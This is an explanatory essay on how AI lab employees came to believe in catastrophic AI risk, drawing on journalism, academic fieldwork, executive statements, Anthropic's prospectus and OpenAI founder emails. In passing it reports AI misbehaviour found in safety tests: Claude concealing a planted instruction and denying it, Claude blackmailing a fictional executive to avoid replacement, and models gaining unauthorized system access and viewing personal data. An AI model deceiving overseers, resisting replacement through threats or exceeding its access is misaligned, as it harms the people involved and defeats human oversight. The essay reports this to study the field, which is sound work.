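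Wong (2026), in the January Atlantic article *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, presents Anthropic as a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers but can't bring itself to slow down. Lewis-Kraus noticed little conflict among the employees, who seemed to him to trust one another and share a mission. Both accounts can be right, because the conflict Wong describes is between the company's warnings and its conduct, and that can last for years in a friendly workplace where most people feel the same discomfort.

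Some of the gloom Lewis-Kraus encountered was grief over the loss of a craft. One engineer told him that the share of his code he wrote himself had fallen from 100% to zero in six months. Lewis-Kraus describes sorrow, fear and resignation among programmers who were watching a skill they loved become unnecessary. He calls the mood "existential gloom", a phrase that is easily mistaken for fear of human extinction in a discussion of AI. A programmer could feel this gloom without believing at all that AI will wipe out humanity.

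The fear of misaligned AI appears more clearly in the staff's daily work. Joshua Batson, a mathematician who studies what happens inside Claude, showed Lewis-Kraus an experiment in which he secretly told the model to steer every conversation to bananas and never admit it. Batson then asked about quantum mechanics, and Claude compared quantum uncertainty to not knowing whether a banana is ripe until you open it. When Batson asked why it had mentioned bananas, it claimed not to know. Batson suggested to Lewis-Kraus that the model might be lying to them, and used an internal tool to see which concepts were active in it at that moment. The tool showed associations with anxiety but also with playful performance, which suggested that Claude was treating the exchange as a game.

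Lewis-Kraus witnessed this scene, so it is about as well attested as any in the inside reporting, though it was also a demonstration for a guest. It still shows these researchers asking, about a silly conversation, whether the model is deceiving them and whether they could tell. They ask because they expect later models to be much more capable and the stakes to be higher.

The same expectation helps explain why, according to the interview, nobody at Anthropic likes lying to Claude. Models learn from material that includes accounts of how people treat models. If those accounts are full of deception, a more capable successor may learn that it can't trust the people who made it, which Lewis-Kraus says could become a serious problem when they need its cooperation. Yet staff have to deceive Claude to test it, because they need to see how it behaves when it may believe a situation is real. People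 who regarded Claude as ordinary software would have little reason to worry about whether its successors trust them.

One such test had Claude handle email at a fictional company. Claude learned that a new executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he called off the replacement. Skeptics said that Claude had merely recognized the plot of a clichéd corporate thriller and played its part. According to Lewis-Kraus, Anthropic largely agreed and didn't claim that the model had developed evil intentions. The company worried that a system that continues stories could do real damage if it mistook a real situation for a story. This concern doesn't depend on thinking that the model is malicious or even conscious. An outside critic later rebuilt the test with more realistic details, hoping to prove that Claude was only play-acting, and found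 just as much blackmail.

The researchers were not uniformly grim, either. Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist on the staff, told Lewis-Kraus that there was nothing mystical about a language model, which is a great deal of multiplication. In his experiments, he inserts a concept into the numbers inside the model and asks what it notices. Earlier models could only invent an explanation for their odd remarks by looking back over the conversation. More recent ones could dimly detect an internal change. When Lindsey inserted the idea of an imminent shutdown, the model reported feeling as if it stood at the edge of a great unknown. Lindsey, who calls himself a skeptic, found this "pretty spooky". He reacted with a mix of unease and curiosity that fell short of dread.

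A reporter's own interests also affect what ends up in an article. One reader of The New Yorker's newsletter, an academic whose books Anthropic had pirated, complained that Lewis-Kraus had accepted the company's view of itself as the good guys and ignored the piracy case. Lewis-Kraus told Fresh Air that he hadn't discussed it much with employees, partly because it didn't bother him much, although his own book was part of the settlement. Similarly, a reporter who finds catastrophe gripping can make employees seem to talk about it often by asking about it often.

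### Who is afraid, and how often

Most people in these accounts seem to feel dread only occasionally. It comes up at lunch or after a strange test result, and then they return to everyday concerns like the servers. Roose says that not every conversation was about existential risk, though dread was "a dominant theme". At Anthropic in 2025, according to Lewis-Kraus, employees' favorite subject of gossip was Claude itself, and they tried to order medieval weapons from its shop for fun. The man who couldn't sleep is the clearest case of constant fear, and there may be others like him who never met a journalist.

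The reporting doesn't support a simple division between frightened safety staff and untroubled capabilities staff. Sutskever had built his career on capabilities, and his anxiety grew along with his excitement. Kaplan's explanation, that people became worried when they saw the models improve, would apply at least as well to the people improving them. Batson and Lindsey, whose research is meant to make models easier to understand and control, come across as fairly calm. This is a very small group, and Roose doesn't give the jobs of his two most worried interviewees, so safety and capabilities staff could still differ on average.

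The effect of seniority is just as hard to judge. At OpenAI the chief scientist talked about bunkers and a new researcher was baffled, while at Anthropic the most frightened people were unnamed employees and the most relaxed was a founder. Whether people were speaking on the record may matter more. Sutskever made his remark in an internal meeting, and the two most worried people in Roose's article are anonymous, whereas Amodei, Kaplan and Mann gave their names and used milder words. This fits Coxon's claim that senior people tone down their fears for the press, but the pattern could also arise because journalists are more likely to print an anonymous remark if it is dramatic.

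### From 2020 to 2026

The accounts suggest that belief inside the labs became darker over time, and then more immediate. In 2020, OpenAI's staff were betting that AGI was far off. By 2023, Kaplan was saying that some people at Anthropic expected it in five to ten years, and one of his colleagues estimated the probability of humanity's end over lunch. By early 2026, Anthropic's engineers had watched AI take over their programming, and in November Axios reported that many employees at both companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely.

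Much of this apparent trend could come from comparing different companies and different reporters. Hao went to OpenAI and wrote mainly about secrecy and money. Roose went to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial, and he wrote about fear. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time of Hao's profile. Elon Musk responded to the profile by tweeting that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high", as Inverse reported. Within about a year Amodei was running Anthropic. Some of the people at Anthropic when Roose visited in 2023 had therefore been at OpenAI in 2020, when they may have been more worried than anyone noticed.

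Sutskever is better evidence of change, because the comparison is between one person's earlier and later conduct. He shifted half of his working time from capabilities to safety, which took more commitment than a remark to a reporter. But he was not a typical employee. It is easier to accept that the staff as a whole felt a growing sense of immediacy, because they could all see AI improve. By 2026, many of them were supervising an AI that could do their jobs, something they could only imagine in 2020.

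### The other labs

Reporters have written far less from inside the other labs about what staff believe. Work on Google DeepMind tends to follow its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, rather than the staff, and accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic mention DeepMind mainly as a rival. Lewis-Kraus told Fresh Air that OpenAI began because Musk and Sam Altman didn't trust Hassabis and Google to develop AI responsibly. Roose writes that every major lab shows some trace of effective altruism's influence, which is a very broad claim to apply to thousands of people at DeepMind. Almost no reporting on Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs is comparable to Roose's weeks at Anthropic or Lewis-Kraus's months there.

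The gap probably makes the belief look more common across the industry than it is. Roose considered Anthropic the lab that most fully embodied effective altruism, and effective altruists were among the first to worry about extinction from AI. Anthropic also had a reason to invite a reporter who wanted to write about danger, because its concern about danger set it apart from its competitors. A company whose staff rarely think about the end of the world has less to gain from such a visit, and an article about them would be duller. Evidence from Anthropic therefore doesn't show what people believe at Meta or at a lab in Beijing, where the staff might be less worried or might only have had fewer chances to tell a reporter about their worries.

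## What academic fieldwork shows about how the belief is learned

Reporters can record that someone at Anthropic puts the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity at 20%, but they rarely find out where that person got the idea. Academics have studied this mostly in the community around the labs, whose student groups, forums and training programs many employees passed through. They have done very little fieldwork inside the labs. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did long fieldwork among American nuclear weapons scientists, but nobody seems to have published anything comparable on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

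More direct evidence may be coming. *Encoding the Future* (Kaplan, 2024) outlines an ethnography of generative AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. It would trace two imagined futures, one in which humanity flourishes and one in which AI destroys civilization, through the researchers' jobs and their lives outside work. NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge reports in *Spencer Kaplan* that he has since done fieldwork among people who build many of the most capable AI systems and often describe those systems as beyond comprehension and control. Neither source reports results. According to Luma's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, the information scientist Shazeda Ahmed has also begun fieldwork on AI engineers' visions of utopia and dystopia. The writer Jasmine Sun, whose "anthropology of disruption" Qureshi describes, interviews people in the industry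 off the record, but as a journalist.

### From the student group to the lab

Ahmed's earlier work is the main academic source on how newcomers learn the belief. She and four colleagues at Princeton began it in spring 2022 and published it in 2024 as *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*.

In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) describes how the team read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. The team then identified which research, fellowships and institutions donors funded, and described what the money produced. They started with grants from the FTX Future Fund, Ahmed recalls in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The fund was the philanthropy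 of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose exchange soon went bankrupt.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, but it is closer to a map of a community, based largely on what that community funded and published. Other researchers can check these sources more easily than an anthropologist's private notes. But grants and forum posts show what the community offered newcomers, who may not have believed all of it. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field, and a talk notice from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, mentions a second project by the same group on how alignment researchers work.

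An "epistemic culture" is the set of shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge, including whose word people trust, what they accept as evidence and where they argue. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina developed the idea by observing physicists and molecular biologists, who check their claims in very different ways. Ahmed told Overthink that people in AI safety post research on web forums without peer review and build on one another's posts very quickly, because they think the problem is urgent.

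Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science undergraduate who wants to think about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine far smarter than people could end humanity. The student then finds online forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company building language models. In the evenings, the student reads forum papers on how to make those models safer. Nobody demands that the student accept anything, but each step puts the student among more people who already take the danger seriously, eventually probably including the student's boss.

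The career step matters most for the labs. Ahmed describes 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, as part of a pipeline into jobs such as alignment work at OpenAI. The nonprofit rates causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board has recommended posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk. A reader who accepts that advice joins a lab to reduce that risk, a reason an ordinary applicant doesn't have.

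Forecasting attaches numbers and dates to the belief. Organizations hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. If a model reaches it early, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than safety research, and that the research needs more money. Forecasts have an advantage over vaguer warnings because they can be publicly proven wrong. But an accurate forecast of test scores only supports the claim that AI is improving quickly, and doesn't show whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

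Prize competitions reach people who never joined a student group. Ahmed found prize pools of up to $1 million for code or papers on technical safety problems, and found that the contests were increasingly held at ordinary computer science conferences. Grants could reach such people too. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed says that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching, and that the professors saw the money as just another grant.

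Those professors show that a person can do this work without sharing the belief. Ahmed also kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise but told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. She told Overthink that many people seem to want somewhere to discuss these subjects without stigma. That is a fairly ordinary reason to join a group, but it could also lead people to adopt the group's opinions. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes based on interviews with people in Berkeley's AI safety and rationalist circles, describes one way this might happen. A newcomer who hopes to find mentors makes the occasional sophisticated remark but otherwise keeps quiet for fear of asking something stupid. If he has doubts about the basic argument, nobody will hear them. Many first-year graduate students in unrelated fields behave the same way.

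### How far to trust the map

Ahmed is a critic of the community she studies. On Overthink, she says many researchers contest AI safety work as pseudoscience and fearmongering. She told UCLA DataX, in *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that she wanted to understand why the pursuit of AGI attracts far more funding than work on AI's everyday harms. The special issue's editors told Hendrix they wanted to collect papers about power that had struggled to get published elsewhere. None of this makes the map wrong, but a more sympathetic team might have described the same student group as a place where people argue about an important question.

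A source with the opposite leaning describes much the same circle, which makes the description more credible. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. The article reports that effective altruists dominate AI safety funding, and that Bay Area researchers often have friends, coworkers and lovers in one another's offices and at the labs. Even people who do alignment work for a living must win "significant trust" from existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, a selective site for technical discussion.

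Transformer also helps explain why the habits persist. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, says that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Peer review can look too slow to someone who believes that. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Peer review in computer science has serious problems of its own, such as overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT, and the forums host some detailed and fair-minded discussion. But on the Alignment Forum, people who already believe time is short do most of the checking, so their approval may make that belief look better tested than it is.

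The definition of the field creates a different problem. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events." *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites this as one of several definitions that limit the field to catastrophe, while others include any harm from AI. Researchers who select a community by its concern with catastrophe will find that its members share that concern. The study by Ahmed and colleagues can therefore show how the belief spreads and who funds its spread, but not what share of safety staff hold it.

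This evidence is also getting old. When Ahmed's essay came out in November 2023, one reader commented that newcomers from fields such as computer security would soon outnumber longtime members and change the community's character. The old routes into the community have become busier. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the program's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* lists beginners' courses, a fellowship for journalists and a boot camp for video creators. But a lab employee hired in 2026 may have first heard the argument from a chatbot, the news or a colleague, and may never have read Bostrom.

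### What happens after people arrive

The best academic evidence from people at the labs comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews about self-improving AI. The 25 people interviewed in August and September 2025 included seven research scientists at frontier labs and four who had left. The interviews covered a narrower subject than extinction, and nobody observed the scientists at work.

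All the current lab scientists said that they regularly discussed ideas about self-improving AI with colleagues. One said that the leaders "talk openly about them" and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that even people who weren't "believers in AGI or something" had these conversations at work, so the topic is more widespread at that lab than the belief. University researchers described nearly the opposite. A PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

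The interviewees gave several explanations for this split. Some said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, which would mean that the labs attract believers more than they teach the belief. A scientist who had left a frontier lab thought people inside believed because they had watched AI improve for years while one argument after another that it would stall turned out to be false. Skeptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

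These explanations lead to different predictions about new hires. If the labs mainly attract believers, most people should arrive convinced. If people become convinced by watching the models improve, many should arrive doubtful and change their minds, as Jared Kaplan told Roose they did at Anthropic. Social pressure would also change minds after arrival, so to tell the two apart, a researcher would need to ask people what had changed their minds and check whether the timing fit. That would require interviewing new hires in their first week and again a year or two later, which none of these studies did.

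Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though that doesn't mean they expected extinction. The most common worries were that it would make every other danger worse and that society would fail to keep up. Some interviewees mainly feared losing their jobs or a single company gaining too much power. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, so the sample probably leans toward people with a strong interest in the topic. Ten joined the study through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from MATS, so some may have come through the pipeline that Ahmed describes.

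The interviews also include slight evidence about China, where reporters have seen little. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that AI companies there are "very application oriented" and just want to make some money. This is one outsider's impression, but it fits the idea that the belief depends partly on where people work and whom they talk to.

### How much the believers agree

If the community simply handed down a doctrine, its senior members should give similar accounts of how AI will go wrong. McLean (2024) roughly tested this in *Big Picture AI Safety* by interviewing 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to give their own views and avoid deferring to others.

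The most common story was the traditional one, in which a misaligned AI pretends to share its operators' goals and then takes control. Seven experts accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Several others saw the danger instead in extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. One worried mainly about people misusing models that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about what the first human-level AI would be like. Seven thought it would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four leaned toward something quite different.

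McLean concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. His counts are uncertain because he didn't raise every topic with everyone. Some of the eight people who neither clearly accepted nor clearly rejected the takeover story may have had an opinion that never came up. Everyone he approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and he looked for a variety of opinions. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which includes some of the most pessimistic people in the field and which several interviewees criticized.

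These results don't refute Ahmed's worry about an "epistemic monoculture," in which one set of ideas crowds out the rest. McLean's experts disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen, but all accepted that one could, which was a condition of being in the sample. When asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, some echoed Ahmed's complaint, citing insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument. Their willingness to say this to an interviewer shows that the community isn't completely closed, but it is small. Krueger co-wrote the study with Field, was one of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* and is quoted several times in Transformer, so these sources are less independent than they look.

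*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, offers a different account of what holds the field together. It combines an analysis of safety experiments, a map of co-authorship, and a study of job advertisements. Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser had given a talk under almost the same title in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), drawing on 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours. The paper describes AI safety as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, a phrase historians of science use for a place where groups with different ideas work out just enough common language to cooperate. On this account, vagueness about what "safety" means is useful because it lets people work together without agreeing on what they are afraid of.

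This would explain how a safety team can include both someone who expects the end of the world and someone who wants an interesting, well-paid job. But job advertisements and lists of coauthors can't confirm it, because they show how an employer wants to appear and who worked together, not what anyone on the team thinks will happen.

### The comparison with religion

Many people have noticed that the community resembles a religion. It has a canon, newcomers who describe being persuaded, and a story that ends in paradise or destruction. Until recently, computer scientists at universities were suspicious of the field. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer it was the suspicion you have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion."

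Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared beliefs about AI to religion in detail well before ChatGPT. For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. He focused mainly on hopes for the technology. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to move their minds into machines and live forever, and Geraci found the same pattern in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, believers feel trapped in a divided world and expect to escape into a new one, with glorified new bodies. The book shows that people saw a promise of salvation in AI before today's kind of lab existed, but it came out the year DeepMind was founded, so it can't show what lab employees believe now.

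The comparison is most useful for explaining why anyone would start such a company. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticizes it, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation. According to Torres, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the idea that superintelligence will bring utopia if it goes well and will destroy humanity by default if it doesn't. Someone who believes that has reason both to build it and to be terrified of it. Profit alone would explain why Google later bought DeepMind, but it doesn't explain well why anyone founded the company when AGI looked like a bad way to get rich.

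Bill Benzon, who had posted on the forum LessWrong for over a year as a sort of participant observer, suggested in a comment on Ahmed's essay that the movement was more like the counterculture of the 1960s than a religion. That comparison fits too. The counterculture didn't require belief in a god, but it also involved shared houses, a private vocabulary and the conviction that everything was about to change.

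The resemblance isn't a reason to dismiss the belief, though critics often treat it as one. Most people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun from a teacher and a textbook, without checking, and how they learned it doesn't affect whether it's true. The worry about AI is also older than the community that now teaches it in places such as effective altruism reading groups, though its age doesn't make it correct. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that the "catastrophe" of machines' dominance would come nearer as they became more capable.

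How people learned the belief affects how strong their agreement is as evidence. If fifty employees each studied the question separately and arrived at a 10% chance of catastrophe, an outsider would have fifty judgments to consider, but if they all absorbed the figure from the same few books and forum threads, the outsider would have something closer to one. The lab employees are probably somewhere in between, since they share sources but many of them also work with the models every day.

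Skepticism can be socially learned too. A professor told Field and colleagues that it is "a cultural thing in academia," where a person who isn't criticizing seems not to know enough. If PhD students keep quiet about an intelligence explosion for fear of looking like crackpots, social pressure also shapes the consensus among academics. Anyone who dismisses the labs' belief because of how people came to hold it would have to dismiss much of the universities' disbelief for the same reason.

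A more serious charge is that no evidence could count against the belief. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They have a stake in this, since they work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. A commenter replied that refusing to consider anything but empirical evidence is itself a way of avoiding an argument. That reply is partly right, because nobody can test what happens when a superintelligence escapes. But the argument for catastrophe includes smaller claims that people can test, such as whether models deceive their users or resist being shut down. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* describes how safety researchers build such tests to make speculative dangers tangible.

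The tests help only if researchers would accept a reassuring result. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming," in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that worried researchers from one tight-knit community may read too much into odd behavior, much as scientists who taught apes sign language in the 1970s saw sentences in the apes' gestures. It treats scheming as a serious danger and calls for stricter experiments.

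The belief can also fail if its predicted dates turn out to be wrong. Speaking in 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either utopia or disaster within three to five years would say if neither came. Their deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029. *When Prophecy Fails*, the best-known study of believers whose prediction failed, is a poor guide because a recent reanalysis has undermined it.

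## How labs present the belief to outsiders

A lab employee can mention a 10% chance of extinction to colleagues who have read the same books and forum posts without explaining it. Company leaders can't assume that shared background when they talk to senators, investors or customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned of catastrophe in public, but how bluntly they speak depends on the audience and what they want from it.

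The labs' best-known warning is the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely, has listed who signed at each company. The signers include four of Anthropic's founders, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI. The statement was easy to sign because it gave no date, didn't mention loss of control, and didn't commit any company to doing anything. It also gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside people who put it at 50%.

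### The same people before different audiences

Sam Altman's message has changed a great deal. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world." In 2023 he still described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us", and urged the Senate to require federal licenses and outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The same year, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that living through the transition to superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

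These quotations come from the Future of Life Institute's summary of the testimony, not a transcript. The licenses Altman wanted in 2023 may differ somewhat from the approval he objected to in 2025, but the two positions are hard to reconcile. He may have changed his mind after watching people use ChatGPT without disaster. Legislators' priorities had also changed. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025 "AI opportunity, not AI risk" was driving many political decisions. Executives who wanted something from Congress therefore had reason to talk about opportunity.

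OpenAI's message varied even within 2025. In a November statement, the company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down. A reader would get a very different idea of OpenAI's views from that statement than from Altman's essay.

Google's leaders emphasize different risks. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has told interviewers that he is very worried about AI systems deceiving people. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out."

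Anthropic's leaders have been more consistent, though they also choose which danger to stress. In 2023, Dario Amodei warned Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years. That danger comes from human enemies, a kind of threat legislators already know how to think about. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, alleges that co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists when he meets government officials. Amodei's warning fits that pattern, but a single example can't confirm it. Outsiders can check little of what is said in private meetings, though Samin suggests asking the officials.

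Amodei's longest public statement on the danger is the January 2026 essay, which he wrote to "jolt people awake". He also wanted to avoid "doomerism", his term for treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Only one of the five risks he covers is AI acting against people on its own. The others are people using it for mass destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the unpredictable effects of very fast change.

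On misalignment, Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably teach a powerful AI to seek power. He thinks it rests on a hidden assumption that an AI single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas his researchers find that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text. He accepts a weaker argument that models already behave in strange ways nobody predicted, that some of this behavior will be persistent and destructive, and that the damage will grow as models become more capable. For example, a model might conclude that it is in a video game and must eliminate every other player to win.

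He then writes that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". In 2025, he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. The two statements are compatible, since a 75% chance of avoiding disaster is good odds, but most readers would find "our odds are good" comforting and the 25% figure alarming.

### What Anthropic told investors

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) discussed how Anthropic's lawyers might explain the belief to people buying shares, and included invented risk factors. One read, "We do not know how our products work. Don't ask us." Anthropic published its actual risk factors less than seven weeks later.

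Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public. The length doesn't mean much, though. The second-longest risk section in Mills' comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products aren't expected to threaten human survival. Many of Anthropic's pages deal with matters like computing contracts and keeping staff.

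ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence in which Anthropic warns of existential risk. In it, Anthropic reports concerns raised inside and outside the company about advanced AI that lacks appropriate safeguards. The State of AI, a little-known industry site, argues that extinction had been easy for Anthropic to talk about until then because it helped the company stand out, but that the company can be held liable for what it puts in a prospectus.

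That is true of prospectuses in general, but it tells us less about this passage. Anthropic is liable for what the sentence asserts, which is only that people have raised concerns. Evan Hubinger had voiced concerns on X the month before, so the sentence would be true even if every executive thought they were silly. Because listing a risk helps protect a company from lawsuits, a careful lawyer would have included the sentence whatever management believed.

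Anthropic's more specific admissions are better evidence. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic would have had little reason to work out how misalignment could corrupt its own safety research if misalignment were only a story for journalists.

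The table compares the prospectus, as quoted by ABC News, Nolan and Mills, with Amodei's essay.

| Subject | Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worried | Amodei himself: a moderate version of the pessimists' case "does concern me" | Unnamed people "within our organization" and outside it |
| What AI might do | Decide to "exterminate humanity" | "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
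| Whether Anthropic would notice | Models can recognize tests, but researchers can increasingly look inside them for signs of deception | Its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" |
| How well its defenses work | Optimistic that a mix of training, inspection, disclosure and laws can deal with the risk | Safeguards "are incomplete" and people have already got around them |

The essay is more frightening about what could happen and more hopeful about preventing it. The prospectus is much duller, but less reassuring about whether Anthropic can control its models. This is partly because a risk section is supposed to list what could go wrong. The hopeful material is in the filing's introduction, where Anthropic promises faster science and cures for major diseases. So Anthropic didn't tone everything down for investors. Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and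 its own willingness to sacrifice profit for safety. The first two rows support him on the danger, but the last two don't.

The two documents differ most on AI that improves AI. In the essay, Amodei writes that this loop has already started and that he can feel "the clock ticking down". In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the same loop is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without the loop. An investor could reasonably see the loop as good news.

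In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is fair, but it applies more to the law than to Anthropic. A risk factor describes how something could hurt the company's business, so a filing has to present even human extinction as a problem for shareholders.

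Customers mostly want to know that the product is safe to use. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic was promoting its "strongest safeguards" after the September alarm. The next month, the company told investors that its safeguards were incomplete. Both claims can be true, because the industry's best safeguards may still not be good enough, but a customer would probably hear only the first.

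### What the founders wrote to each other

The simplest version of the marketing charge is that executives don't believe in the danger and talk about it to make their products sound powerful. If so, they should express no real fear in their private messages, or should discuss fear there as a way to sell. If they are sincere, they should express fear in private before they have anything to sell, and it should affect their plans.

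The emails among OpenAI's founders are the best available test. OpenAI's blog posts and Musk's lawsuit against Altman made many of them public, and the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and he wanted to mention it in researchers' employment contracts.

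This is roughly what we would expect if the belief were sincere, and the bylaw is the strongest evidence because it would have limited what the company could release. But Altman was also seeking support from Musk, a very rich man who had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the year before. Anyone pitching an AI lab to him in 2015 would have been wise to mention safety, so these emails were partly a sales pitch, even though they were private.

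The founders' discussions of publicity are more useful because they show what the founders thought would attract support. Greg Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to researchers. Musk wanted a version that would get the public to root for them, with a link to a longer one for recruits. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman in December 2015. Both men then drafted openings that promise to benefit humanity, to put that ahead of profit and to keep AI out of the hands of a few. Neither draft mentions extinction, which suggests that the founders did not think fear would attract recruits or public support.

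OpenAI's founders were less candid about openness. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI research away could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever replied to his co-founders that as they got closer to building AI, it would be "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now, for recruitment purposes. Musk answered, "Yup." When a fact checker from Wired asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman proposed saying that this was best for the world in the short term but might not be later, if a technology was dangerous. His proposed answer acknowledged that the policy might change but didn't mention recruitment. The founders did shape their message to attract people, but they did so by promoting openness rather than fear of AI.

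Much of the fear in the emails is of other people. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, adding that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017, when the founders were fighting over who would run OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman made a similar argument against Musk. They told him the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that they also reminded him of his own worry that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". They may well have meant it, but they were also using the fear to win a dispute over control of the company.

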